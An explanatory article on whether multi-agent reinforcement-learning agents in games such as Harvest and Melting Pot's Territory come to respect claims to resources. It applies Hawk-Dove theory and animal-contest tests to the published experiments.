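# Territory and resource claims among reinforcement-learning agents

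## What would count as respecting a claim

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards whatever brought it more reward. Since 2017, researchers have put groups of these agents into simulated worlds with too little food or land to go round, and some of the agents come to hold part of the world and keep the others out. An early example is the orchard in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), where agents can fire a beam that removes a rival from the game for a while. In the Territory games of Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent tests from DeepMind, agents mark what they hold with paint.

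The results look a lot like property, but it is harder to tell whether they really resemble it, because an agent may stay off a neighbour's patch for different reasons. It may have learned a rule that favours whoever already holds the patch, or a beam may have hit it every time it came near. A viewer sees the same empty border in both cases. Biologists faced this problem with animals in the 1970s, and most of the tools for solving it come from them.

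### How the agents learn

Perolat and colleagues describe their orchard as a partially observable Markov game, and the description fits most games of this type. In the orchard, the state is the position of every apple and every agent. Each agent picks an action, such as moving or shooting. The state and all the agents' actions together determine the probabilities of the next state, and each agent then receives its own reward. "Partially observable" means that no agent observes the whole state. In the orchard, each agent sees only a window of pixels. An agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into probabilities of actions.

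An agent's return is the total reward it collects in an episode, one run of the game from start to reset. The agent usually learns to maximise a discounted sum instead, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1 that shrinks a reward for every step of delay. At 0.99, a common choice, an apple 10 steps away counts for 0.90 of an apple now, one 100 steps away for 0.37, and one 500 steps away for less than 0.01. Defending a patch takes time now and yields harvests later, so a claim is worth defending only if the harvests come soon enough to count.

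Most of the experiments use independent learners. Each agent learns from its own observations and rewards and treats the other agents as part of the environment. This would be sound if the others had fixed policies, because each agent would then face an unchanging single-agent problem, as *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out. But the others are learning too. Suppose an agent discovers an unguarded corner full of apples, and some hundreds of episodes later its neighbour has learned to fire at anyone who goes there. The same action after the same observation now has a different result. The usual proofs that learning will converge assume this doesn't happen. According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a survey of the theory, independent learners may therefore fail to converge except in special settings, although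 they often perform acceptably in practice.

So a border that researchers observe at the end of training may be stable or may still be shifting. It also reflects the agents' adjustment to particular partners. In some studies, including *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021), researchers train a single network on the experience of all the agents, so each agent only ever meets copies of itself.

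### The Hawk-Dove contest

The standard model of a dispute over a resource is the Hawk-Dove game. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, used it to ask when animals should fight. Two contestants compete for a resource worth V. A Hawk escalates until it wins or suffers an injury, which is a loss of C. A Dove displays, and retreats if the other escalates. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining V or losing C, so each averages (V − C)/2. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gains V and the Dove gets nothing. Two Doves average V/2 each.

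Maynard Smith and Parker looked for evolutionarily stable strategies, meaning those that, once the whole population plays them, leave a rare newcomer playing anything else worse off. If the newcomer ties against the majority strategy, it must do worse against other newcomers than the majority does. When the contestants are indistinguishable and the injury from losing a fight, C, exceeds the value of the resource, V, the stable strategy is to escalate with probability V/C. For V = 2 and C = 4, each contestant escalates half the time and averages a payoff of 0.5.

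If one contestant is already there when the other arrives, and both can tell which is which, each can play Hawk as the owner and Dove as the intruder. Biologists call this rule "Bourgeois". On the usual assumption that each contestant is the owner half the time, the average payoffs are as follows, with the values for V = 2 and C = 4 after each formula. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland give the same formulas.

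| Payoff to | against Hawk | against Dove | against Bourgeois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 = −1 | V = 2 | 3V/4 − C/4 = 0.5 |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 = 1 | V/4 = 0.5 |
| Bourgeois | (V − C)/4 = −0.5 | 3V/4 = 1.5 | V/2 = 1 |

The last column shows why neither Hawks nor Doves can spread among Bourgeois players. Two Bourgeois players never fight. Each gets the resource when it is the owner and walks away when it isn't, which averages 1. A Hawk among them gets 2 when it is the owner, because the intruder walks away, but −1 when it is the intruder, because the owner fights, so it averages 0.5. A Dove gets a half share, worth 1, when it is the owner and nothing when it is the intruder, so it also averages 0.5.

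The Bourgeois player's payoff minus the Hawk's is (C − V)/4, which is positive only when C is larger than V. If the prize is worth more than the harm from injury, fighting is the better choice in either role, and the rule breaks down. No strategy is stable when C equals V (lecture notes, *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, University of Helsinki, 2011).

The opposite rule is to play Dove as the owner and Hawk as the intruder, so that every newcomer displaces whoever is in place. Swapping the roles doesn't change the arithmetic, so this rule also earns V/2 against itself and resists Hawks whenever C exceeds V. A lone Bourgeois player in such a population fights as an owner, for −1, and shares as an intruder, for 1, so it averages 0 while everyone around it averages 1. Both rules are conventions in the strict sense that each is worth following because the others follow it.

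Yet the reverse rule is close to absent in nature. Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, knew of only two species that show it, a social spider and a captive fish. They explain its rarity by arguing that V and C depend on how the population behaves. In their model, fights kill some of the animals without territories. Intruders then face fewer competitors for the next vacancy, which makes waiting more attractive, while owners only gain from having fewer rivals. They ran the model with 1,000 random choices of parameters, each time starting from a population that always fights. The population ended with full or partial respect for owners in 592 cases, went on fighting in 398, and reached the reverse rule in 10. This is decent support for expecting respect for owners among animals that can die from fighting. It applies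 less well to games where a beam removes a rival for a few dozen steps, because a rival that soon returns leaves no vacancy.

Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, criticized the Bourgeois rule, which is stable only if the cost of losing a fight, C, exceeds the value of the resource, V. Where everyone respects owners, territories last and vacancies are rare, an animal without a territory can expect almost no offspring if it yields. It therefore has almost nothing to lose by fighting, so C shrinks towards zero and the condition fails. Grafen called this the desperado effect. Similarly, a learning agent shut out of all the food loses no reward while it sits out a penalty, so it is likely to keep trying. Respect for claims is more plausible in worlds where an excluded agent has another source of reward.

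The payoffs translate easily to programs that learn within a lifetime instead of evolving, with reward in place of offspring, but the stability argument translates less cleanly because independent learning can behave very badly in theory. Still, *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks* (2018) notes that relatively simple learning rules can pick up conventions of this type, in which players coordinate on an outside cue such as a coin toss or ownership. So it's at least possible for reinforcement learners to arrive at the Bourgeois rule, or at the opposite rule, in which owners yield to intruders.

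### Why a quiet border proves little

Two agents with neighbouring apple patches might go a thousand steps without either entering the other's. Respect would explain this if each follows a possession convention, a shared pattern in which the holder keeps the resource and others yield even though they might win a fight. Deterrence would also explain it, if each has learned that crossing the line leads to a zapping fight it is likely to lose. The agents may also be indifferent to the other patch for reasons unrelated to the neighbour. The trip may be too long. With a discount factor of 0.99, apples 60 steps away are worth a little over half as much as apples underfoot, so an agent with food at home stays there even when nobody guards the other patch. The other patch may also lie outside the agent's observation window and so have no effect on its behaviour.

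The easiest explanation to rule out is indifference, meaning that others stay away from a resource because they don't want it. This can be tested by removing the holder and seeing whether anyone moves in. Maynard Smith and Parker discuss an experiment in which the ornithologist John Krebs removed male great tits from their territories in a wood and found that males from outside the wood replaced them. So the outsiders wanted the territories, and something about the previous owners had kept them away. Maynard Smith and Parker suggest three possible reasons: the owner was there first, it was larger or older, or it had ranked higher in the winter flock. Removing the holder doesn't show which of these is right.

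Counting who wins fights is of limited help in judging whether intruders respect ownership. Grafen pointed out that an animal looking for a territory will provoke owners into showing themselves and then leave, so that it can find the weakest one to attack in earnest. An observer would record each of these retreats as a win for the owner. Kokko and colleagues add that owners can win most fights even where intruders show no respect at all, because strong fighters accumulate as owners. They recommend looking at how often an encounter leads to a challenge. They cite a study of cichlid fish that obscured this rate by leaving out every case in which the intruder retreated without a fight, which was 95% of the total.

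The absence of fights is also ambiguous because it can depend on a threat. A Bourgeois population is peaceful because its owners would fight intruders who didn't retreat. In *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, Parker and Rubenstein call the way an animal behaves when it does fight its reserve strategy. They argue that a rule that settles contests by role is stable only if the reserve strategy is damaging enough, even though a population that follows the rule normally never shows it. Respect in this literature therefore always depends on a threat. A convention differs from plain deterrence in that the threat is roughly equal on both sides and role alone decides who backs down.

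### Four tests

We can apply four tests to the evidence on learning agents, and an experiment may well pass some and have no bearing on others.

An agent can follow the Bourgeois rule only if it can tell whether it is the owner or the intruder. *Asymmetric games*, a chapter of Maynard Smith's 1982 book on evolutionary game theory, assumes that both contestants know their roles for certain. When they don't, contests can escalate. Maynard Smith and Parker report an experiment by Gilbert on swallowtail butterflies, whose males hold hilltops and whose intruders normally leave with little contest. Gilbert let two males occupy the same hilltop on alternate days for two weeks, so that each was in effect the owner, and then released both on the same day. They fought for a long time and damaged each other. Whether software agents can tell who arrived first depends on what their observations contain.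 Perolat and colleagues write the policy as a function of the current observation, so an agent in their orchard can react to where a rival is standing but has no obvious way to react to who arrived first. Paint on a wall can carry that information, but if others can paint over it, it records the latest claim instead of the earliest.

One test of whether agents respect a claim is whether an intruder yields even when it would probably win a fight. Suppose the holder always fights, and the intruder gains V if it wins, with probability x, and loses C otherwise. Fighting then earns the intruder xV − (1 − x)C on average, and yielding earns it 0. With V = 2 and C = 4, yielding is better as long as x is below two thirds, so an intruder that wins six fights in ten should still yield, but one that wins eight in ten should fight. Maynard Smith and Parker derive the same threshold for contests between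 a larger and a smaller animal. An informative experiment would therefore give the intruder a modest advantage, such as a slightly longer beam, and let learning continue. Disarming the holder would be too strong a change, because no convention in this theory survives when a challenge carries no risk. And if researchers disarm the holder after switching learning off, the intruder will keep avoiding the patch out of habit, because it cannot observe that the beam no longer works.

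According to *Mice in social conflict show rule-observance behavior enhancing long-term benefit*, newcomers in some species of butterflies, damselflies and social spiders retreat from a prior resident regardless of its fighting ability, which would count as respecting a claim. The butterfly evidence is contested. Kokko and colleagues describe later experiments on the speckled wood butterfly, long the textbook example, in which contests always broke out immediately and the more aggressive males tended to become the residents.

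One test of whether agents respect a claim is to swap the holder and the intruder and see whether their behaviour reverses. The cleanest animal example is the primatologist Hans Kummer's work with hamadryas baboons, which Maynard Smith and Parker also recount. Kummer gave a male 15 minutes to bond with an unfamiliar female while a second male looked on. When the second male entered the enclosure, he avoided conflict and left the pair alone. Later Kummer repeated the experiment with the same two males in reversed roles and a new female, and again the first arrival kept the female. Strength cannot explain both results. The swap distinguishes what Grafen calls respect for ownership from respect for owners. This check is especially necessary with independent learners, because each has its own network and one of them may simply have become the aggressive one. If the same agent wins in both roles,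 the outcome depended on that agent and not on who held the territory. If the newcomer wins both times, the group has learned the reverse rule. The test doesn't work properly if only one agent is armed, because the weapon and the role always go together.

One test of whether agents respect a claim is whether they still do so with unfamiliar partners. Maynard Smith and Parker did not count peaceful borders between neighbouring birds as evidence for their theory, because the neighbours had probably fought before and remembered it. Agents that have trained together for thousands of episodes have a similar shared history, so testing them means replacing some of their partners with agents they have never met. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) includes tests of this kind for a Hawk-Dove game. In one, a single agent under test joins seven pre-trained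 players that all play Dove, and in others the strangers specialise in Hawk. An agent that has learned to yield to everybody, or to attack everybody, will do badly in one or the other. Failing such a test does not necessarily show that a group lacks a good convention. Two groups with opposite conventions will clash when they mix, for the same reason that the lone Bourgeois player earned 0 among followers of the reverse rule, even though each convention may have worked well within its own group.

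## Territories held by force in a shared orchard

The 2017 orchard is a good first case for these tests because researchers have rebuilt it many times, usually under the name Harvest. Perolat and colleagues designed it to model common-pool resources such as fisheries and pastures, where users can hardly keep each other out and whatever one takes leaves less for the rest. Standard economic theory predicts that self-interested users will exhaust such a resource, an outcome known as the tragedy of the commons. Many human communities avoid this, often by negotiating rules. The agents can't negotiate, and Perolat's team wanted to see what they would learn by trial and error alone.

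### The orchard and its measures

Twelve agents share a grid of apples and walls. At each step an agent can move one square in any direction, turn left or right, stand still, or fire a beam. It sees up to 20 squares ahead and 10 squares to either side, with itself in blue and every other agent in red. Picked apples grow back at a rate that depends on how many apples remain within two squares of the empty spot.

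| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait if nothing else changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | never |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 10 steps |

Once the last apple in a cluster is gone, nothing grows there until the game resets after 1,000 steps. Suppose one apple remains, with ten empty spots nearby. Each spot has a 1% chance of regrowing an apple per step, so a new apple appears after about ten steps, and growth speeds up as the cluster fills. An agent with the cluster to itself should therefore leave the last apple alone. With rivals nearby, another agent will probably eat the apple it spares. Perolat and colleagues trained an agent alone on a small map, and it learned a nearly optimal route that kept the apples growing.

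The beam removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps. A hit doesn't directly change either agent's reward, but the victim cannot harvest while it is gone, and the shooter loses the time it spends chasing and aiming. The beam is five squares wide. Its length is 20 squares in the general description of the simulation but 10 in the account of the main experiment, so it is unclear how large an area one agent could cover.

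Each agent learns with its own deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the expected return of each action given the current observation. The agent chooses actions at random at a rate that falls from 100% to 10% during training, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. The networks are small, with two hidden layers of 32 units, and the discount factor is 0.99.

An agent can get better at harvesting while the group earns less, so individual returns are a poor guide to the group's performance. Perolat and colleagues therefore track four measures. Below, N is the number of agents, T the length of the episode and Rⁱ the return of agent i.

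- Efficiency is the group's reward per step, U = (Σᵢ Rⁱ)/T, averaged over episodes.
- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality: E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rⁱ − Rʲ| / (2N Σᵢ Rⁱ). It equals 1 when all agents earn the same. If one agent out of twelve took everything, it would be 1/12.
- Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards, S = (1/N) Σᵢ tⁱ, where tⁱ is the average step at which agent i receives a reward. Steady harvesting through 1,000 steps gives about 500, and steady harvesting that ends halfway gives about 250.
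- Peace is the average number of agents in play, P = (NT − Σᵢ Σₜ Iⁱₜ)/T, where Iⁱₜ is 1 if agent i is in time-out at step t and 0 otherwise. With twelve agents and no hits it is 12.

None of these measures records where an agent is. A group with twelve peaceful private plots and a group that wanders freely without fighting could have the same scores, so evidence of territory has to come from other data.

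### Why more fighting went with more food

Training on a large open map went through three phases. For roughly the first 900 episodes, which Perolat and colleagues call naïvety, agents moved more or less at random and apples stayed plentiful. The agents soon stopped tagging each other, which makes sense because removing a rival gains an agent nothing when there is enough for everyone. They also learned to head for the densest clusters of apples, and sustainability slowly fell.

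The tragedy phase began at around episode 900, when the agents had become good enough at harvesting to pick every apple on the map. By about step 500 of an episode, no apples were left and no more could grow. At the low point, the agents collected less than half as many apples as they had at the start of training, when they acted randomly.

From around episode 1,500, in the phase called maturity, efficiency and sustainability recovered while peace declined. Efficiency eventually rose slightly above its original level. Agents first learned to tag rivals when apples were very scarce, which left more for the shooter, and then learned to do so when apples were increasingly plentiful. The habit probably spread this way because Q-learning passes the value of a good situation back to the steps that led to it. An agent that has learned the value of having few rivals during a shortage will come to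 value removing them earlier.

Fighting increased the food supply because agents in time-out don't eat. Each hit removes a harvester for 25 steps, so one hit about every six steps would keep four of the twelve agents off the map on average. The remaining eight can harvest freely without wiping out the clusters. When Perolat and colleagues repeated the training with the beam disabled, sustainability ended considerably lower, and agents frequently exhausted the apples before the episode was over.

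This comparison is good evidence that tagging protected the apples, but little evidence that agents held territory. Twelve agents tagging at random could also keep the number of harvesters down without holding a particular place or learning any restraint.

### One armed agent

Perolat and colleagues tested whether agents would take over land by giving the beam to only one of the twelve. That agent learned to control an area and drive the others out. Over repeated runs, the armed agents stayed in a smaller part of the map than the unarmed ones, as measured by the variance of their positions, and collected more apples. The unarmed agents depleted most of the map, while the armed agent generally kept a healthy stock of apples inside its territory.

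This result fits the economic argument for private property. An owner who can keep others out will also receive the future harvests, so it has a reason not to overuse the land. The other agents probably didn't stay away out of indifference. The land outside was mostly bare and the land inside still had apples, so any unarmed agent close enough to see them had a reason to go in.

The experiment can't show whether agents respect claims. The intruders had no weapon and could not have won a fight, so deterrence alone would explain their retreat. The swap test also can't be run with only one armed agent. The experiment does show that exclusion can emerge without anyone programming it, which is what the researchers set out to test, but giving one agent such a large advantage made that result fairly easy to get.

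### Walls and the first agent to learn

In a further experiment, Perolat and colleagues gave every agent a beam and compared four maps, some of which made exclusion easier than others. The basic map had four walled regions with one entrance each. Two variants kept the same number and arrangement of apples, but one added two entrances to every region and the other removed the interior walls. The last variant kept the single entrances but packed the apples in the top left region closer together, so they regrew faster.

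Making it easier for agents to exclude others led to greater inequality. An agent that learned to guard an entrance before the others did could take most of the reward for a long time. To find out whether such a lead lasted, the researchers picked the agent that had done best in the first 1,000 episodes of a run and followed its reward afterwards. On the basic map, its advantage eventually faded. On the map with one richer region, the other agents never caught up. On the maps with extra entrances or no walls, being first gave no advantage. Because the agent was chosen for its high early reward, only the later episodes are informative.

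A plausible reason for the difference is that the basic map has four equally good regions, so agents that are slower to learn to guard an entrance can still take one of the others. When there is only one rich region, an agent that already knows how to hold it can keep practising, while the others never get the experience they would need to take it.

Here "first" means first to learn, not first to occupy the region. The game resets after every episode, and only what is stored in the agents' networks carries over, so an agent that holds the rich region in episode 3,000 has had to get there and defend it again. If the same agent succeeds every time, the most natural explanation is its skill, not the other agents' respect for the first occupant. An experiment would settle the matter if it started the usual holder outside the region, with another agent already established there, and recorded which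 one ended up with it. No such experiment accompanies the four maps.

### Who gains from tagging

Perolat and colleagues also asked whether agents would do better to give up the beam. They used a Schelling diagram, which reduces a complicated game to a choice between two policies, in this case tagging and not tagging. They put trained agents into groups with different numbers of taggers and non-taggers, then averaged the returns of each type. The diagram shows how the average returns of a tagger, a non-tagger and the whole group change as the number of other agents that don't tag increases.

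After 3,000 episodes of training, the taggers' curve lay above the non-taggers' curve everywhere, so an agent was better off tagging no matter what the others did. The only Nash equilibrium, meaning a situation in which no agent gains by changing its own choice, was for all twelve agents to tag. The group as a whole did best with five taggers and seven non-taggers. Individual incentives therefore led to more tagging than was good for the group, though some tagging was better than none.

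The incentives changed during training. After 500 episodes, when an agent gave up tagging, all the others earned less, whether they tagged or not. After 3,000 episodes, once more than five agents were non-taggers, another agent giving up tagging helped the remaining taggers and hurt the non-taggers. This is probably because a tagger can easily keep a non-tagger out of its area, so the non-tagger has to share what is left with the other non-taggers.

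The equilibrium holds only for a choice between these two policies. A Bourgeois agent, which fights as the owner and yields as an intruder, doesn't clearly belong to either group because it would use the beam only sometimes. The diagram therefore shows that agents gain nothing by disarming, but it doesn't show whether a rule about when to shoot could persist.

### Could these agents have respected a claim?

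The 2017 agents had very little information for telling an owner from an intruder. Their networks had no memory, all rivals looked the same, and the land showed no sign of who had used it. An agent that met a rival among some apples therefore couldn't tell whether the rival had been there for 500 steps or had just arrived, or whether the rival was the one that had tagged it a moment ago.

Position might serve as a substitute for remembering who arrived first. On the maps with single entrances, an agent can see whether it is inside a region facing the door or outside facing in, and a small network without memory could learn to shoot in the first case and turn back in the second. This would work like an ownership rule as long as the agent inside got there first. If such a rule had emerged, an agent would hold its region against newcomers of equal or somewhat greater strength and turn back at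 the entrance to another agent's region. Perolat and colleagues report rewards and inequality for these maps, but not how often an agent at an entrance decided against a challenge, which is the figure biologists recommend looking at.

The game also gives intruders little reason to yield, because it rarely meets the Hawk-Dove condition that the loser of a fight must lose more than the resource is worth. An agent that is hit loses 25 steps of harvesting. Suppose it earns *a* apples per step outside a patch and would earn *b* inside. With a discount factor of 0.99, the lost steps are worth about 22*a*, while moving into the patch permanently is worth 100(*b* − *a*). The loss exceeds the gain only if *b* is less than about 1.2 times *a*. If the winner keeps the patch only for the 25 steps that the loser is away, the limit rises to twice *a*. These rough estimates leave out travel and aiming time.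 But when the common land is bare, *a* is close to zero and an intruder has almost nothing to lose, which is the desperado problem from animal contests.

The peace measure doesn't help either, because it rises whenever hits fall, whatever the reason. The agents also never met unfamiliar partners in a way that would show whether a border survives such encounters. Mixing taggers and non-taggers for the Schelling diagram created new groups, but the researchers compared their average returns, not who held which land. The 2017 evidence therefore supports only a claim of exclusion.

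### Later versions of the orchard

Later studies suggest that the recovery in the third phase is fragile. Wu (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, rebuilt the game with ten independent DQN agents that could see five squares in each direction. Without any additions, the average return per agent peaked near 67 early in training and then fell to about 50, while sustainability fell from about 480 to 260. Training continued beyond 5,000 episodes, long after the 2017 agents had begun to recover, but Wu describes no recovery. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), the two baseline learners also peaked, then dropped and settled well below their peak, with hardly any apples left at the end of an episode.

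Selfish agents, which each receive only their own reward, also overharvest when trained with a different kind of learning algorithm. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt several Melting Pot games to run faster and trained agents with PPO, an algorithm that improves the policy directly in small steps. On the open harvest map, selfish agents reached a mean return of 67, while agents that shared a common reward reached 420. Selfish agents did little better on a map with two defensible rooms, where they reached 71. On all the harvest maps, they left fewer than two apples standing on average, compared with about 18 to 24 under a common reward.

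Nobody has isolated the reason for these differences. The number of agents probably doesn't explain them in Wu's version, since ten harvesters put less pressure on the apples than twelve. The narrower view may matter, because an agent that sees only five squares ahead has less warning of intruders. The PPO agents in the main training curves of Guo and colleagues also shared a single network, so no agent could learn to guard a door before the others did.

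The beam also works differently in the harvest game of *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026), where a hit sends the target to a random spawning location. The target is soon harvesting again, so tagging can't reduce the number of harvesters the way a 25-step removal does. Under most of the study's algorithms, tagging fell almost to zero and the apples lasted to the end of the 500-step episode, so something other than a reduced population must have preserved them. One likely cause is the training method, since the study builds on HAPPO, an algorithm designed for teams with a shared goal.

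*Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (Caftory, Zemach and colleagues, 2026) describes the third phase as one in which agents balance immediate reward against preserving the commons. Wu attributes the recovery to the exclusion of competitors and explicitly not to voluntary restraint. The 2017 results fit Wu's account better, because the agents' restraint depended on tagging. Caftory and colleagues did find voluntary restraint under scarcity in their own experiments, but their agents spared apples because the training reward favoured it. That reward came from a model trained on judgments of whole episodes, for example which of two was more peaceful or more sustainable.

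#### Changing the weapon and the stakes

Several versions of Harvest change how easy it is to hold land. In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021), the beam covers a three-by-three block of squares, an agent has to wait four steps between shots, and a hit removes the target for 50 steps. The beam in the 2017 game covered at least 50 squares. A guard with the shorter beam has to stay much closer to the border it defends, but each hit removes an intruder for twice as long. The difficulty of defending land may therefore differ considerably between two studies that both report "tagging in Harvest".

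*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) gives payoffs for a small version with two agents, in which an agent can stun only a neighbour on an adjacent square. An agent defects by stunning the other and harvesting everything. If one agent defects, it earns about 0.9 per step and its victim about −0.01. If both defect, each earns about 0.06. An agent facing an attacker therefore does slightly better by fighting back than by giving way, since it has nowhere else to go and the attacker destroys the supply anyway. This is the reverse of the Hawk-Dove game with a high cost of injury, where yielding is the better reply to a fighter, so a possession convention would be hard to establish here.

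In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) trained ten independent DQN agents, with the usual 25-step removal of tagged agents, and gave five of them a wider beam. The group ended in conflict, with low peace, and the wide-beam agents tagged more effectively. In principle, this is close to an experiment that could separate respect for others' patches from force, because a wider beam is a modest advantage and both sides remain armed. However, the study measured returns, sustainability, peace and the number of tags for each type of agent. None of these is tied to a place, so they cannot show whether wide-beam agents still turned back from patches that others already held.

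In a second variant, five agents received a reward of 0.5 per apple and five received 1.5. Among the plain learners, the low-reward agents were more aggressive. Apples were the only source of reward, and multiplying all of an agent's rewards by the same number doesn't change which policy is best for it. The difference must therefore come from the learning process, perhaps from how the size of rewards affects how quickly a network's estimates change. When the researchers added a penalty for receiving a different total reward from the rest of the group, the low-reward agents selectively tagged the high-reward ones, which narrowed the gap. Changing the reward can thus easily produce aggression against those who have more, with no claim to land on either side.

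#### Telling rivals apart

Wu's agents can tell rivals apart to a degree, which the 2017 agents could not. Each agent forms an opinion of every other agent it sees. It sees a rival in red if that opinion is negative and in yellow otherwise, including when it has not yet judged the rival. Opinions of an agent fall when it eats one of the last two apples in view, when there are no apples around, or when it fires at an agent in good standing. They rise when it stands next to one of the last two apples and leaves it uneaten. Agents can also share opinions, and each receives a bonus or penalty based on its own reputation. With these additions, average returns rose above 110, more than double the baseline, and the groups were more peaceful.

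The colours show how an agent has behaved, not what it owns. The rules also discourage holding a territory, because an owner who fires at a well-behaved newcomer loses reputation and therefore reward, while the newcomer loses nothing by entering. The agents therefore learned to fire mainly at those with a bad reputation. When opinions spread through the whole group, a larger share of the tags hit agents with a negative reputation, but rewards also became less equal. Wu suggests that an agent with a bad reputation was then vulnerable to repeated time-outs and had little chance to recover it.

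Memory could also let agents know who came first, but it seems to reduce how much they produce. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), agents with recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, produced less in a harvest game than agents without memory. Doubling the training to 14 million frames barely helped most of them, and in one setting the agents ended up fighting with beams. The agents were trained with added social preferences, and nobody tested what they remembered about each other, so the result mainly suggests that adding memory doesn't automatically lead to better use of the commons.

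*OpenSocialJax* (2026) includes a harvest game in which five agents, called A to E, play five trials of 400 steps each. The patches stay in the same places throughout, while the rules of regrowth and the value of each colour of apple are hidden. Language models can already keep track of names and past events, and an agent able to recognise the others could remember who had worked which patch in an earlier trial. The game is therefore a better setting for studying prior claims than the 2017 orchard, where nothing the agents could observe carried over from one episode to the next.

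#### Territories without shooting

Agents can also divide land without force. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), a language model wrote programs for Gathering, a related game of apples and tagging, and revised them based on feedback. With detailed feedback, it wrote a program that assigns each square to the agent that can reach it in the fewest steps, taking walls into account. Each agent collects from its own squares and never fires the beam. With sparse feedback, the model wrote a program that divides the field into fixed vertical strips and adds an elaborate combat routine. This program wastes time on combat and earns less.

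The borders in the first program depend only on how close each agent currently is, not on a possession convention that favours whoever was there first. They shift as the agents move, and the program leaves out any agent in time-out, so the others get its land immediately. When it returns, it gets whatever land is nearest. The agents don't need to trust each other, because the program reads everyone's position directly from the simulator. This works well for dividing labour among cooperating agents, and it shows that peaceful borders can arise without deterrence or respect for prior claims.

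Researchers can also make ownership visible in the game world. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), a commons game has regions visibly marked as each agent's territory. Any agent can still walk into another's region and eat its apples, so a mark keeps others out only if they have a rule about marks. Experienced agents started with strong beliefs in a set of norms, while newcomers started with low prior belief in any. The marks let an agent see whose region it is in, which it could not do in the 2017 game. But the designers chose the owners and gave the experienced agents their norms, so the agents did not have to win a claim or learn by trial and error that respecting one benefits them.

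## The rules and incentives of Melting Pot's Territory games

An agent in the Territory games claims a wall by painting it in its own colour, which shows the other agents whose it is, whereas nothing on the ground in the 2017 orchard showed who had been using it. The agent then receives a small reward from time to time until another agent paints over the wall or destroys it. DeepMind released two of these games, Open and Rooms, with the first Melting Pot in 2021. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) changed some of the rules and added a third game, Inside Out.

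### Three maps

The three games have the same rules but different maps. Each agent sees an 11-by-11 window of squares that reaches nine squares ahead, five to either side and one behind. The map sizes below come from *Territory*, the documentation of a 2026 port of the games to PettingZoo, a common programming interface for multi-agent games.

| | Open | Rooms | Inside Out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
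| Players | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Starting positions | Close together in an open space, some way from any wall | Each in a separate room | Around the outside of a maze |
| Layout of the walls | Denser in some parts of the map | Around each room | Random, new in every episode |
| Map size in squares | 39 × 23 | 21 × 21, with edges that wrap around | 23 × 23 |
| Squares per player | about 100 | 49 | about 106 |

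In Open, the agents start together and the walls are spread unevenly, so some agents will probably end up with more walls than others. In Rooms, each agent starts inside what Agapiou and colleagues call its "natural territory". An agent that leaves the map on one side comes back on the other, so no room has a safe outer side.

A peaceful border in Inside Out is better evidence that agents are responding to each other's claims than one in Rooms. In Rooms, an agent can keep the peace by painting the walls around it and staying put, without looking at anyone else's colour. The baseline agents train for a billion steps, so they have plenty of time to learn this habit. In Inside Out, the maze changes in every episode, so agents can't memorise a border. Agapiou and colleagues write that agents there have to reach tacit agreements quickly, on terrain they have not seen before.

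### How agents gain and lose walls

All walls start grey and unclaimed. An agent claims a wall by touching it with a paintbrush or by flinging paint up to two squares ahead. In the 2022 rules, fresh paint has a dull colour and gives no reward. If nobody paints the wall again for 25 steps, the paint dries, the colour brightens, and the wall starts to reward its owner at random moments, at a rate of 0.01 per step. If each reward is 1, the owner receives one every 100 steps on average. The owner doesn't have to be nearby to receive it.

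Agents can harm their neighbours with paint or with the zapping beam. Paint travels two squares, so an agent beside a wall two squares thick can paint both layers, including the one facing the player on the other side. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that this player might reasonably see this as somewhat aggressive, though less so than using the beam. Two hits from the beam permanently destroy a wall, leaving open floor that anyone can cross. Two hits also remove a player for the rest of the episode, so it earns nothing more, and all its walls immediately become unclaimed. In the orchard, by contrast, a tagged agent returned after 25 steps.

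Some of these rules differed in the 2021 release. The 2022 column below follows the October 2023 revision of the report by Agapiou and colleagues.

| Rule | 2021 release | 2022 release | 2026 port |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Games | Open, Rooms | Open, Rooms, Inside Out | Open, Rooms, Inside Out |
| Ways to claim | Touch, or a beam of length 2 | Touch, or paint flung 2 squares | Facing the wall with the brush, or a short paint beam |
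| Delay before a wall pays | 100 steps | 25 steps | 25 steps |
| Sign that a wall is paying | White and grey plus sign | Brighter colour | Dry paint |
| Reward rate per paying wall | 0.01 per step | 0.01 per step | 0.01 per step, in rewards of 1 |
| Hits to destroy a wall | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Hits to remove a player | 1 | 2 | 2, and the first one freezes the player |
| Removed player's walls | Become unclaimed | Become unclaimed | Become unclaimed |

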